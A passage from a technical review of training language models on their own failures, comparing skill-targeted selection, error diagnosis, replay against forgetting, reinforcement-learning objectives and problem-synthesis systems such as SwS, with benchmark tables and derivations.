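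He and colleagues began with a list of about 130 mathematical skills, such as modular arithmetic or solving equations, and had GPT-4o-mini label every question with up to five skills needed to solve it. They tested the student on the 1,000 validation questions and used the reward-model rule to identify about 500 as difficult. For each difficult question, GPT-4o-mini read the student's solution, explained what was wrong with it and named two or three skills that the student had failed to apply. They call the resulting record a missing-skill profile.

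He and colleagues used the profile in two ways. The first, a form of reweighting, draws five training questions for each missing-skill entry in the profile, so skills the student lacks more often get proportionally more draws. If "solving equations" accounts for 150 of 1,250 entries, it gets 12% of the draws. The second, synthesis, gives GPT-4o three training questions that require a missing skill and has it write two new ones, with three solutions for each. The researchers keep a new question if at least two of its solutions reach the same final answer.

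For comparison, they built two datasets that start from the same difficult questions but ignore the missing skills. An embedding model picks the training questions most similar to each difficult question, and the student trains either on these or on new questions that the teacher writes from them. All four datasets have about 4,000 different questions and 9,500 question-answer pairs. An untargeted dataset, drawn from all 7,500 training questions, also has 9,500 pairs. These are the scores on the 4,000 test questions after fine-tuning.

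| Training data | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 26.0% | 44.0% | 55.8% |
| Untargeted | 27.8% | 45.2% | 56.6% |
| Selected by similarity | 27.4% | 46.0% | 57.5% |
| Selected by missing skill | 32.4% | 51.5% | 58.4% |
| Written from similar questions | 28.4% | 48.8% | 56.4% |
| Written for missing skills | 34.5% | 50.2% | 59.4% |

On the two Llama models, selecting by skill scored 5.0 and 5.5 points higher than selecting by similarity. With 4,000 questions, the standard error of each score is about 0.8 points or less, so chance in which questions were on the test can't explain gaps this large. The 0.9-point gap on Qwen might be due to chance. He and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for each method, using its accuracy on MATH. This may have raised all the fine-tuned scores a little.

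Selecting training examples by similarity was hardly better than not targeting. It scored 0.8 and 0.9 points higher than the untargeted data on the two larger models and 0.4 points lower on the smallest.

Training questions chosen for their similarity to a failed question can miss the skill the student lacked, as one failure shows. The question describes an ellipse and a circle that passes through its foci, and asks for an unknown constant k. The student set up the geometry correctly and reached an equation equivalent to k − 1 = 1, but it simplified this wrongly, decided that the equation held for every k and concluded that the question had no single answer. The teacher wrote a new question about the distance between the foci of an ellipse when it worked from similar questions, and one about solving an equation with a square root when it worked from the missing skill.

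The students often seem to have failed questions because of a skill other than the question's main topic. The skills they most often lacked were basic ones, such as solving equations and manipulating algebraic expressions. For Llama-3.2-1B, neither the original training set nor the questions selected by similarity concentrated on these skills. An embedding mostly reflects a question's topic, so when a student fails a question about ellipses because of weak algebra, selecting by similarity tends to find more questions about ellipses.

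The retrieval step in Logics-STEM has the same weakness. Given the ellipse question, it would look for documents on ellipses and foci, which would help if the model doesn't know what a focus is. Some of the science failures may well come from similar gaps in knowledge, since a question about an unfamiliar molecule probably calls for a document about that molecule. He and colleagues show that similarity is a poor guide when the student knows the topic and makes a mistake elsewhere. They worked with small models on school-level mathematics that those models had probably already studied, so their results don't show that similarity also fails when knowledge is missing.

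The comparison also doesn't show why the skill-based data worked. The skill method uses the student's wrong solution, while the similarity method uses only the question, so the methods differ in the information they use as well as in how they choose data. Since the three students mostly lacked the same skills, extra practice in basic algebra might have helped any of them. He et al. could have tested this by training one student on data chosen using another's profile.

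Their results also complicate the argument about support. Reweighting used no new questions, only new wordings of the solutions, yet it did about as well as synthesis. With Llama-3.2-3B, reweighting averaged 36.5% over nine mathematics benchmarks and synthesis averaged 37.2%, and the gap was no larger for the other two models. So these students could still learn a lot from questions already in the training set. Synthesis had a clearer advantage on test questions that the reward model had marked as difficult, scoring 31.7% with Llama-3.2-3B compared with 26.6% for reweighting.

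### Finding the mistake behind a wrong answer

Yao, Wang and Huang (2024) had tried a similar idea in *Error-driven Data-efficient Large Multimodal Model Tuning*, with models that take both images and text. Their method looks for the step where the student went wrong. The teacher model gets the question without its image, along with a hint that the correct answer is 60% likely to be right. It then reads the student's reasoning one sentence at a time. The mistake is the first sentence that makes the teacher favour the student's wrong answer by a set margin, if that preference lasts for a set number of sentences.

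In one example, a student had to say whether two magnets would attract or repel each other, but it misread which ends faced each other. The teacher named the missing skill as "identifying the poles of a magnet". Yao and colleagues then searched a dataset of 1.55 million existing examples for those that required this skill, and fine-tuned the student on them.

They compared selection by missing skills with random selection and with selection by similarity to the validation questions. With 10,000 training examples, average accuracy over seven tasks was 67.1% for random selection, 69.4% for similarity and 71.6% for missing skills. With 100,000 examples, similarity was no better than random selection (71.6% against 71.8%), while missing skills reached 73.8%, compared with 73.3% for training on the full dataset.

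With 10,000 examples, searching with the text of the mistaken step instead of the name of the skill lowered accuracy at matching images with captions from 77.7% to 69.8%. So the student's wrong answer wasn't enough without a description of what went wrong. However, the dataset was indexed by skill, which put any other kind of search at a disadvantage.

Two failures can have the same cause even when the task descriptions share almost no words. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* describes an AI agent that had to follow every classical artist on Spotify with at least 16 followers. It followed five and missed a sixth because it looked only at the first page of results. In a separate task on Venmo, a payment app, it accepted only two of ten payment requests for the same reason. The paper's system, Forge, labels both failures "incomplete paginated search" and can then write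 tasks for other apps that test the same weakness. A search for texts similar to the Spotify task would probably have found more tasks about music.

For each kind of failure, Forge writes four types of variation: new cases where the correction applies, cases where it doesn't, cases where one small change alters the right answer, and cases with added distractions. A model trained on only the first type might apply the correction everywhere.

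Their main example of this also shows how a doubtful answer key can affect new training questions. One question asked which actor played Marty McFly in *Back to the Future* and co-hosted a particular Emmy ceremony. The model answered Michael J. Fox, but the key had Michael Andrew Fox. Forge recorded this as a failure to give the right form of a name and wrote four questions about it, one of which asks for the full name of the actor who played Agent J in *Men in Black*. The new questions are fair because they specify which form of the name to give. The original question didn't, so the model may never have had the weakness that the new ones address.

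A teacher can also infer missing skills without reading any solutions. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses the DINA model, a statistical model that education researchers developed for tests in which each question requires a known set of skills. DINA assumes that a student who has every required skill answers correctly except for an occasional slip, and that any other student can only guess:

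P(correct) = 1 − slip rate, if the student has every required skill

P(correct) = guess rate, otherwise

If a student usually gets ellipse questions right but fails those that also involve solving equations, the model infers that the student is weak at solving equations. It allows for slips and guesses, so one unlucky answer has little effect. It needs an accurate list of the skills each question requires, and it can't detect a weakness in a skill that isn't on the list.

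### Variations with known answers

Xiaomi-OCR-0 turns images of documents into text, and its developers could avoid wrong teacher answers almost entirely. They write the content and layout of each page before rendering it as an image, so they already know the correct transcription. Automatic checks then compare the image with the transcription.

The developers start with two measurements on each region of a page from real documents. First, eight other document-reading models transcribe the region, and the developers measure how closely the three that agree most with the rest match one another. Second, they run their own model on the region several times and measure how much its output varies. If the other models agree and their own model's output varies a lot, the region becomes a candidate failure.

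This rule favours regions that the model misreads in different ways and excludes those it misreads the same way every time, although repeated failure is usually the best sign of a real gap. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* acknowledges that repeated outputs can agree and still be wrong. But agreement among the other models suggests that the region is readable, and variation in the model's own outputs suggests that it sometimes gets the region right. In that respect, the rule resembles the preference in reinforcement learning for questions that a model solves about half the time.

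An AI agent then sorts the confirmed errors into recurring patterns, such as merged table cells or nested formulas. The agent rebuilds each failed region from templates, compares the copy with the real image and adjusts the copy until the two are close. It then varies the copy's text, fonts, layout and image quality but keeps the feature that caused the error. This avoids the problem with Betty's second wallet, where the new question dropped one of the steps that might have caused the mistake.

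The developers also generate material that isn't based on observed failures, such as rare scripts and unusual page layouts, wherever their collection has few real examples. This can fill gaps that the test documents don't reveal. They report experiments on several parts of their training method, but none that removes the failure-driven examples, so it is unclear how much those examples contributed to the model's scores.

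*Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) does include such a comparison. The task is to turn a written description, such as a factory's costs and limits, into equations that a computer can optimise. Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B were trained by reinforcement learning, one on 3,000 existing problems and the other on 3,000 error-driven problems generated from them. The second copy scored higher on most of the six benchmarks. Since both sets had the same size and source, the difference must come from the rewriting, though rewriting the problems without targeting errors might also have helped.

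### Dependence on the teacher

Lee and colleagues compared LLM2LLM, their early version of the method, with several alternatives. A student trained on only 100 grade-school mathematics problems scored 1.6%. With 500 extra examples from AugGPT, which rephrases every training question whether or not the student got it wrong, it scored 18.1%. With 471 extra examples from LLM2LLM it scored 23.7%, compared with 19.9% with 471 more human-written problems. On TREC, where the task is to sort questions by the type of answer they call for, the student scored higher with real data (89.2%) than with LLM2LLM examples (78.8%).

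Targeting failures may not explain the advantage over AugGPT, which rephrases examples without targeting failures. When Lee and colleagues replaced the usual ten rounds with a single round of 490 examples, accuracy was 16.3%, below the 18.1% for AugGPT. On CaseHOLD, a legal dataset, one round gave 59.9% and AugGPT 63.4%. The gains came from repeated rounds, perhaps partly because ten rounds offer more chances to pick a good test score. Logics-STEM uses a single round, though with far more data and a much stronger student.

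The teacher in LLM2LLM writes new examples only from the original problems, because its examples sometimes contain logical errors. If it also wrote from its own examples, those errors could pass from one generation to the next. For instance, if each generation introduced errors into 5% of its examples and later generations inherited them all, 40% of the examples would contain an error after ten generations. When Lee and colleagues let the teacher write from generated examples too, it produced 4,302 new examples instead of 471, but accuracy fell from 23.8% to 18.3%.

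A better teacher helped up to a point. With 74 starting problems, the student reached 11.8% with Llama-2-70B as the teacher, 15.0% with Airoboros, a fine-tuned version of the same model, and 19.8% with GPT-4-Turbo. But it reached 19.6% with GPT-3.5, a considerably weaker model than GPT-4-Turbo. The Llama and Airoboros examples were also less varied, so errors in them may not be the main reason they worked less well.

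The choice of teacher seems to matter less when the teacher only selects examples. When Yao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the open model LLaVA-OneVision-72B, average accuracy with 100,000 examples fell only from 73.8% to 73.0%. Their teacher chooses among existing examples that have answers, so a bad diagnosis makes the model practice the wrong skill but doesn't put a wrong answer into the training data.

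Diagnoses of a model's errors are often wrong. Yao and colleagues' method found the mistaken step in 65 of 100 errors, and they may have used the same 100 to tune it. In He and colleagues' work, GPT-4o-mini judged 70% of its own skill labels correct, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from a different company, agreed with only 43% of the labels.

Selection can still work with labels this poor because it depends on totals over hundreds of failures. Suppose one skill really accounts for 20% of a student's failures and another for 2%. If 30% of the labels are wrong and spread evenly over 18 skills, the measured shares are about 16% and 3%, so the first skill still gets about five times as much practice as the second. But if the teacher writes "solving equations" whenever it can't tell what went wrong, that skill will rank first for every student. "Solving equations" was among the most common missing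 skills for all three students, which may reflect a real weakness, the teacher's habit or both.

A teacher also can't reliably write solutions to problems it can't solve itself. Filters that require its answers to agree tend to discard these problems, so the new data contain the fewest examples where the teacher is weak too. He et al. argue that the teacher needn't be much stronger than the student. Their teacher, GPT-4o-mini, scored 69.1% on MATH, only 13 points above Qwen2.5-3B before training, and Qwen still improved by up to 3.6 points. The two Llama models, which started much further behind the teacher, improved more, by 7.5 and 8.5 points.

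## Running the second stage: supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues ran the second stage both ways, by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, starting from the same first-stage model.

### Mixing new examples with old ones

For fine-tuning, they used the mixture P1 from their theorem, in which λ is the share of first-stage data. They combined 34,000 failure-driven examples with 0, 10,000 or 30,000 first-stage examples, so λ was 0, 0.23 or 0.47. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed after the second stage.

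| Benchmark | Questions | No first-stage data | 10,000 first-stage examples | 30,000 first-stage examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | −1.67 | +0.41 | +1.46 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | −2.50 | −0.83 | 0.00 |
| BeyondAIME | 100 | −1.56 | +0.81 | +1.44 |
| HMMT 2025 | 30 | −0.42 | +0.62 | +1.87 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | −1.85 | −1.50 | −1.45 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | −2.15 | −0.92 | +0.22 |
| Average of the six | | −1.69 | −0.24 | +0.59 |

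Failure-driven data alone lowered all six scores. AIME 2025, for example, fell from 85.62% to 83.12%. Chance could explain a drop that size on a 30-question test, but if each score were independently as likely to rise as to fall, all six would fall only one time in 64. The roughly equal mix raised four scores, left one unchanged and lowered MATH-500.

Before the second stage, the model got only about 6 of the 500 MATH-500 questions wrong. After training on the best mix, it got 13 wrong. It attempted each question four times, so luck in the attempts probably can't explain the difference. MATH-500 makes up more than half of the 888 questions. Across all 888, the model trained on the best mix answered about 4 fewer correctly than the first-stage model, even though the average of the six scores rose. Whether this second stage helped therefore depends on how much weight the target gives to easier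 problems.

The proof in Logics-STEM favours leaving out first-stage data because it assumes that questions the model gets right have an average gradient of zero. Even if that is true at the start, it means only that the loss on those questions is flat at that point, and the loss can still rise once training has moved the model's parameters some distance away.

Suppose that moving the parameters a distance d lowers the average loss on failures by d and raises the average loss on successes by d²/2. If failures make up 15% of the target, the target loss is 0.011 lower at a distance of 0.1 but 0.031 higher at a distance of 0.5. Training only on failures would keep moving the parameters from the first distance to the second, because the loss on failures keeps falling. Including first-stage examples counteracts this movement, because the loss on them also starts to rise.

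The drop may also be partly due to the change of teacher between the two stages or to differences in run length, which ranged from about 1,600 to 3,000 steps. Xu and colleagues didn't run the most informative comparison, a second stage on 30,000 first-stage examples alone. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain on the four benchmarks came from the failure-driven examples and how much from longer training.

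### Forgetting and replay

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities during new training. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model to add numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, then to add modulo 1,000. With each new task, the model lost the ability to do the earlier ones. They then repeated the training, but before each new task they froze a copy of the model and had it write examples of the earlier tasks. With these examples in the training data, the model forgot nothing.

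Replay data can also go into a penalty on how much the model's predictions change. The usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(a ‖ b) = Σ_y a(y) · log[a(y) / b(y)]

which is zero when the distributions a and b are identical and grows as b gives less probability to what a makes likely. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Penalising the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model on replay text almost eliminated forgetting, whether the text came from the model itself or from another model's pretraining data. Ordinary next-token training on the other model's data made forgetting worse than using no replay at all, possibly because it gave the model yet another distribution to learn.

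Replay in Logics-STEM also uses ordinary training, but on examples from the model's own first stage, which should be safer. Its main limitation is that the first-stage data and the benchmarks both consist of mathematics and science, so the experiments don't show what happened to the model's other abilities. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader mix that combines some of the base model's original post-training data with new responses from the unmodified model, partly to preserve its ability to converse and follow instructions.

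Replay can't help much if a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per parameter. It could get better at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. Lower learning rates also reduce forgetting but require more steps. Xu and colleagues used a quarter of their first-stage learning rate in the second stage.

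Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replay can even improve performance on the new task. They trained 150-million-parameter models on general web text and then on a small amount of mathematics, code or instruction data. Mixing web text into the last stage lowered the loss on the target data by as much as up to 1.87 times as many target examples would have. With 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay raised web navigation success by up to 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%.

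This result fits poorly with an argument about matching distributions, because the target loss fell even though adding web text moved the training data away from the target. The benefit was largest when the earlier stage had included little of the target data, and it disappeared when that stage had included 75% of it. Failure-driven training is meant for material the first stage lacked, so the 30,000 old examples in Logics-STEM may have helped the model learn the new ones as well as retain what it knew.

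### Leaving out what the model already does well

*Learning from Evolving Errors* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) directly compared training on failures with training on everything. It used on-policy self-distillation, in which a student model attempts a problem and a frozen copy of it, with access to a reference solution, gives a preferred probability for every token of the attempt. The student learns to match those probabilities. Qwen3-4B averaged 63.1% on three mathematics competitions when it learned from all its attempts and 62.5% when it learned only from failed ones. The gap is about half a question out of 90, so leaving out the successes probably made little difference, and it did not improve the score.

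Evidence also supports leaving some examples out. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi et al., 2026) compares the current loss on each fine-tuning example with its loss before fine-tuning began. In every batch, it skips the share of examples whose loss has fallen the most. The aim is to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, so the main metric is pass@16, the share of questions the model solves at least once in 16 attempts.

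They tested this on OLMo-3 7B, an open model. On MBPP+, a set of programming problems, single-attempt accuracy fell from 53.0% to 51.4%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) rose from 74.7% to 78.8%. Models that started reinforcement learning from these checkpoints finished as much as 3.9 points ahead in single-attempt accuracy.

This rule differs from a failure weight in two ways that probably matter. It skips examples whose responses the model has already learned to reproduce, not every question the model answers correctly. It also recalculates the loss in every batch, so an example can return to training if the model starts to forget it. The failure weight in Logics-STEM stays fixed.

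### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

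The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model from its original state, measured by the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task's questions. A simple curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence small because it trains on the model's own attempts, which mostly makes some of the responses the model already gives more common. Training on a teacher's solutions can move the model much further.

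The image experiment shows that the choice of training responses matters more than the algorithm. The network had to label pictures of digits, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would change the network least and used them for supervised training. After this training, the network forgot less than it did after reinforcement learning.

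*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The paper explains that this is surprising because supervised training pushes a model to cover every kind of response in the data, while reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on a few, so one might expect reinforcement learning to drop old behaviour faster. In a simplified model with several kinds of response, reinforcement learning can shift one towards the new task and leave the rest alone, although it can forget more than supervised training when there is only one kind.

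Li and colleagues compared the two methods on 15,650 mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lowered the average accuracy of two Qwen3 models on two general benchmarks, by 9.6 points for one model and 9.8 for the other, and even lowered their mathematics scores. Reinforcement learning on the same problems lowered the general average by only 0.4 points for both models and raised their mathematics scores.

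The results in Logics-STEM fit this pattern. Reinforcement learning lowered the model's MATH-500 score by 0.45 points, compared with 1.45 for the best fine-tuning mix, and gave a slightly higher average over the six benchmarks (81.2% against 80.7%). But a model that learns from its own correct attempts has nothing to learn from on questions it always fails.

### The distribution that reinforcement learning aims for

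For a single question x, the reinforcement learning objective that Xu and colleagues analyse is to maximise

E_π[A(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π0)

Here π is the distribution of responses after training, π0 is the first-stage model's distribution, and A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The KL term penalises change, and a larger β weakens the penalty.

The best π has an exact formula. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting everything into one sum gives

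−(1/β) · Σ_y π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / (π0(y | x) · exp(βA(x, y)))]

The denominator inside the logarithm is almost a probability distribution, but it doesn't add up to one. If Z(x) is its total over all responses, dividing by Z(x) gives the tilted distribution

π*(y | x) = π0(y | x) · exp(βA(x, y)) / Z(x)

and the objective becomes

[log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*)] / β

Training can't change Z(x), so the best it can do is to bring the KL divergence to zero, which happens when π equals π*. In other words, training multiplies the probability of every right response by exp(β) and then rescales everything to add up to one. If the model's pass rate was p, it becomes

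p′ = p · exp(β) / [p · exp(β) + 1 − p]

With β = 3, the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of exp(3), or about 20. A pass rate of 0.1 becomes about 0.69, and 0.001 becomes about 0.02. A pass rate of zero stays at zero for any β, just as no importance weight can make up for missing examples.

A language model gives a nonzero probability to almost any response, so a pass rate is rarely exactly zero. But reinforcement learning can reward a right answer only after the model has produced one. If the pass rate is p, the chance of at least one right answer in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With the 8 attempts used in Logics-STEM, that chance is 57% for a pass rate of 0.1 and 0.8% for 0.001.

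The tilt also preserves the relative probabilities of correct responses. If the model writes terse correct solutions four times as often as clear ones, it will still do so afterwards unless the reward also depends on clarity.

### Correcting the questions and correcting the answers

The tilted distribution describes how the model answers a given question and has no effect on which questions come up in training. Xu and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to correct the answers and failure-driven data to correct the mix of questions, P1(x), which they argue is closer to the target's mix.

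The formula gives less support to changing the question mix than they suggest. Z(x) and π* depend on the question but not on how common it is, so the best distribution of answers to a geometry question is the same whether geometry makes up 10% of training or 50%. The mix would make no difference to a model that reached the optimum on every question. It matters in practice because training stops before that point and because the model uses the same parameters for every question, so practice on one affects the others. These are good reasons to choose questions carefully, but the formula doesn't cover them because it describes only the tilted distribution at the optimum, not how a model learns.

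### Why always-failed questions give no signal

GRPO weights each attempt by its advantage over the other attempts at the same question. Fatemi analyses a version that leaves out the division by the standard deviation. In that version, if 2 of 8 attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all 8 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect.

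The average squared advantage in a group is p(1 − p), where p is the share of right attempts. This is 0.1875 in the example. The same factor appears in the average gradient, which for a question with pass rate p is

p(1 − p) · (g_right − g_wrong)

where g_right and g_wrong are the average directions that would make right and wrong attempts more probable. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the factor to √(p(1 − p)), but both versions are zero at pass rates of 0 and 1.

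Failure weighting is strongest at a pass rate of zero, where this signal vanishes. The table compares the two for a developer who samples questions in proportion to one minus the pass rate. Their product is roughly how much each question contributes to training overall.

| Pass rate | Failure weight, 1 − p | GRPO signal, p(1 − p) | Product | Chance that 8 attempts include both right and wrong answers |
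|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 15% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.081 | 57% |
| 33% | 0.67 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 96% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 57% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The product peaks at a pass rate of one third, so failure weights shift GRPO towards harder questions, but they also waste computation. If the model never solves 60% of the questions and solves the rest half the time, failure weighting spends 75% of all attempts on questions the model can't learn from, compared with 60% under uniform sampling.

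The score filter in Logics-STEM deals with this after the model has made its attempts. If the score reflects only correctness, the filter removes exactly the groups of 8 attempts that are all right or all wrong. Xu and colleagues report that without the filter, accuracy and response length tended to collapse early in training. But they also switched off a filter for overlong responses at the same time, so removing either filter could have caused the collapse.

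Their reward also has a component that gives wrong answers partial credit for longer reasoning and penalises repetition. When they removed this component, the trained model scored below the first-stage model on five of six benchmarks. On HMMT, for instance, it scored 70.8%, compared with 71.5% before reinforcement learning and 74.8% with the component. Most of these differences are small, but they suggest that the failure-driven questions alone were not enough to produce the gains.

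The comparison with ordinary GRPO is also mixed. Training on questions written from science failures raised the average over six benchmarks by 1.7 points above the GRPO baseline, and training on questions written from mathematics failures raised it by 0.2. Xu and colleagues don't specify which questions the baseline used.

### Setting hard questions aside

The remedy that takes the least compute is to stop training on questions the model always fails until it can solve them. Fatemi keeps questions with an intermediate pass rate p in a queue and trains on those with the highest p(1 − p). Questions the model always solves go into one pool, and questions it never solves go into another. Every 10 steps, the model retries one question from the solved pool and three from the unsolved pool. If it starts failing a solved question or solving an unsolved one, that question returns to the queue. The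 solved pool therefore gives some protection against forgetting, which a fixed failure weight doesn't.

Fatemi tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 mathematics problems, more than 60% of which the model could rarely or never solve. One batch in eight was sampled at random to keep training from narrowing to a few problems. Throughout the 250 training steps, the model trained with prioritized sampling was almost always ahead of one trained with uniform sampling on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

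Fatemi describes this small trial as a proof of concept. The uniform run covered the dataset only once, so it never returned to a problem. Retrying three unsolved problems every 10 steps allowed at most 75 retries, far fewer than the number of problems the model could hardly solve. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether hard problems become useful later. Prioritizing also makes the advantages larger on average, so he warns that learning rates chosen for ordinary GRPO may be too high.

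### Starting partway through a solution

A question's pass rate also depends on where in an attempt the model starts. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, use this to make questions the model nearly always solves more useful for training. They have the model continue from the beginning of one of its rare wrong attempts. They test cuts at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the attempt, and choose the one from which the model recovers closest to half the time. Raising p(1 − p) from 0.0475, its value at a pass rate of 0.95, to 0.25, its value at 0.5, is a more than fivefold increase.

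They applied this to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 2,147 training problems that the model had solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 40.6% |
| The nearly solved problems, from the start | 40.7% |
| The same problems, from inside a wrong attempt | 44.5% |
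| The same number of new problems with pass rates near 50% | 44.0% |
| All problems with pass rates of 120 in 128 or lower | 41.7% |
| The wrong-attempt set plus those lower-pass-rate problems | 42.3% |

A single test with a binary failure weight would discard almost all of these 2,147 problems as successes. But they were as useful as new medium-difficulty problems when the model started from its own mistakes. Adding problems that the model failed more often reduced the benefit. Training made the model better at recovering from wrong steps, with the mild drawback that it was also more likely to abandon right ones.

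This method makes questions harder, so it doesn't help with those the model always fails, which need to be made easier. Li and colleagues describe several systems that do this by giving the model part of a correct solution, or a hint that becomes more detailed if it keeps failing, until some attempts succeed and GRPO can compare them with the failures.

Li and colleagues' method doesn't need a correct attempt. When the student fails, a generator with access to the reference solution quotes the first flawed step and writes a hint that doesn't reveal the answer. A frozen copy of the student reads the hint, and the student learns to match that copy's token probabilities from the flawed step onwards. The student then tries again with the hint, for up to three rounds. Even a question it never solves can produce a useful gradient. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.8% on the three competitions when it wrote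 its own hints and 66.7% when a larger model wrote them, compared with 62.3% for GRPO.

### SwS: writing questions at the right difficulty

When a model always fails a question, developers can also train it on easier, related ones. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) built the most complete system of this kind, *SwS* (self-aware weakness-driven problem synthesis).

It starts with 200 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, mostly on MATH-12k, a set of 12,000 competition problems. Many of an untrained model's failures disappear quickly with practice, so Liang and colleagues look for the ones that don't. A problem counts as a weakness if

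- the model's accuracy on it never reaches 50% in any pass through the data, and
- the trend in its accuracy is downward.

For Qwen2.5-7B, this identified 915 problems. The trend condition as written excludes problems the model fails on every attempt, because their trend is flat, although Liang and colleagues say they want to capture problems the model consistently fails. And if a problem's true pass rate is low and constant, its measured accuracy will still trend downward about half the time by chance.

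The system then divides a million new problems among categories such as algebra and geometry, in proportion to the failure rate in each. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lists the concepts behind each failed problem. The system combines concepts from the same category, favouring those that often appear together or have similar meanings, and Llama then writes a problem for each combination. One failed problem concerned two points on opposite sides of a triangle's plane. A new problem built from its concepts is to find the distance from a point to the centre of a circle, given the angle between two tangents. The two problems share little beyond basic geometry, so this method follows the original problem less closely than rewriting it would.

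Language models first judge whether each new problem is clear and solvable. In the run for the largest student, they rejected 78% of the problems. A reasoning model then answers each remaining problem several times, and the system keeps the problem only if at least half the answers agree. Finally, the student attempts each problem 8 times, and the system keeps those with a pass rate p between 25% and 75%. Within that range, p(1 − p) is at least three quarters of its maximum.

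Like other pass-rate rules, the difficulty filter also removes problems with wrong answer keys. One generated problem defined D as the midpoint of a side and then made one half of that side 3 units longer than the other. The filter removed it because the student never gave the listed answer, 15/2. Liang and colleagues tested this on MATH-500, which has known correct answers, using a fairly weak model to generate the answer keys. The model's most common answer was right on 85.4% of all questions, on 94.4% of those where at least half its answers agreed, and on 97.5% of those where the student also gave that answer at least a quarter of the time.

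The student then trains for 600 more steps on the original problems and 40,000 new ones. The baseline trains for the same number of steps on the original problems alone. The scores below are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks. Liang and colleagues count a single run on each of the two AIME sets, but the last column uses the 32-run averages they also report.

| Model | Baseline | With new problems | Gain | Gain with AIME averaged over 32 runs |
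|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.4% | 42.9% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7% | 56.7% | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.9% | 58.3% | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.7% | 68.4% | 7.7 | 4.3 |

The gains are real but smaller than the main figures suggest, particularly for the largest model. Its baseline scored 6.7% on AIME 2025 in the single run but averaged 24.6% over 32 runs. For the general 7B model, another 2.8 points of the gain come from AMC23, which has only 40 questions.

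The system also depends on a capable problem writer. When Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote, checked and answered its own problems, the gain was 1.2 points, or 0.4 using the 32-run averages. It was too lenient when checking its own problems, and it could already solve nearly half of them on every attempt.

The bigger weakness is that the baseline received no new problems. It trained on the same 12,000 problems roughly 50 more times, and by then many of them must have stopped producing any training signal. Almost any set of 40,000 new problems of reasonable quality might have helped. Open-Reasoner-7B, also built on Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 53.3% after training on human-written problems that didn't target its failures. Its training differed in other ways, but its score suggests that new problems could account for much of the 10-point gain.

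A separate experiment tests targeting more fairly. Liang and colleagues selected the 40,000 existing problems from Big-Math, a large public collection, that were most similar to the 7B model's failures, taking more from the categories where it failed most. They compared these with 40,000 random problems from the same collection. The targeted set gave higher accuracy across the benchmarks, though they show the results only as curves.

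They also found that the model soon solved most of the random problems on every attempt, while the targeted ones stayed difficult for longer. So the targeted set may have worked better because it was harder, whether or not it matched the model's weaknesses. This is plausible because, in another of their experiments, easy generated problems gave the fastest improvement, but the gains soon levelled off, while medium and hard ones kept helping. Comparing the targeted problems with random ones that had the same pass rates would have distinguished the two explanations.

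## Controlled comparisons with random and uniform data

A fair test of failure-driven training needs other comparisons besides a run on equally difficult random problems. Suppose a model scores 60% after its first stage and 66% after a second stage on 30,000 examples written from its failures. To measure how much the failures contributed, developers have to repeat the second stage on other data for the same number of steps. The scores below are invented.

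| Second-stage data | Score |
|---|---|
| First-stage examples again | 62% |
| 30,000 new examples written from random questions | 64% |
| 30,000 new examples of the same difficulty as the failure-driven ones, written from another model's failures | 65% |
| 30,000 new examples written from the model's own failures | 66% |

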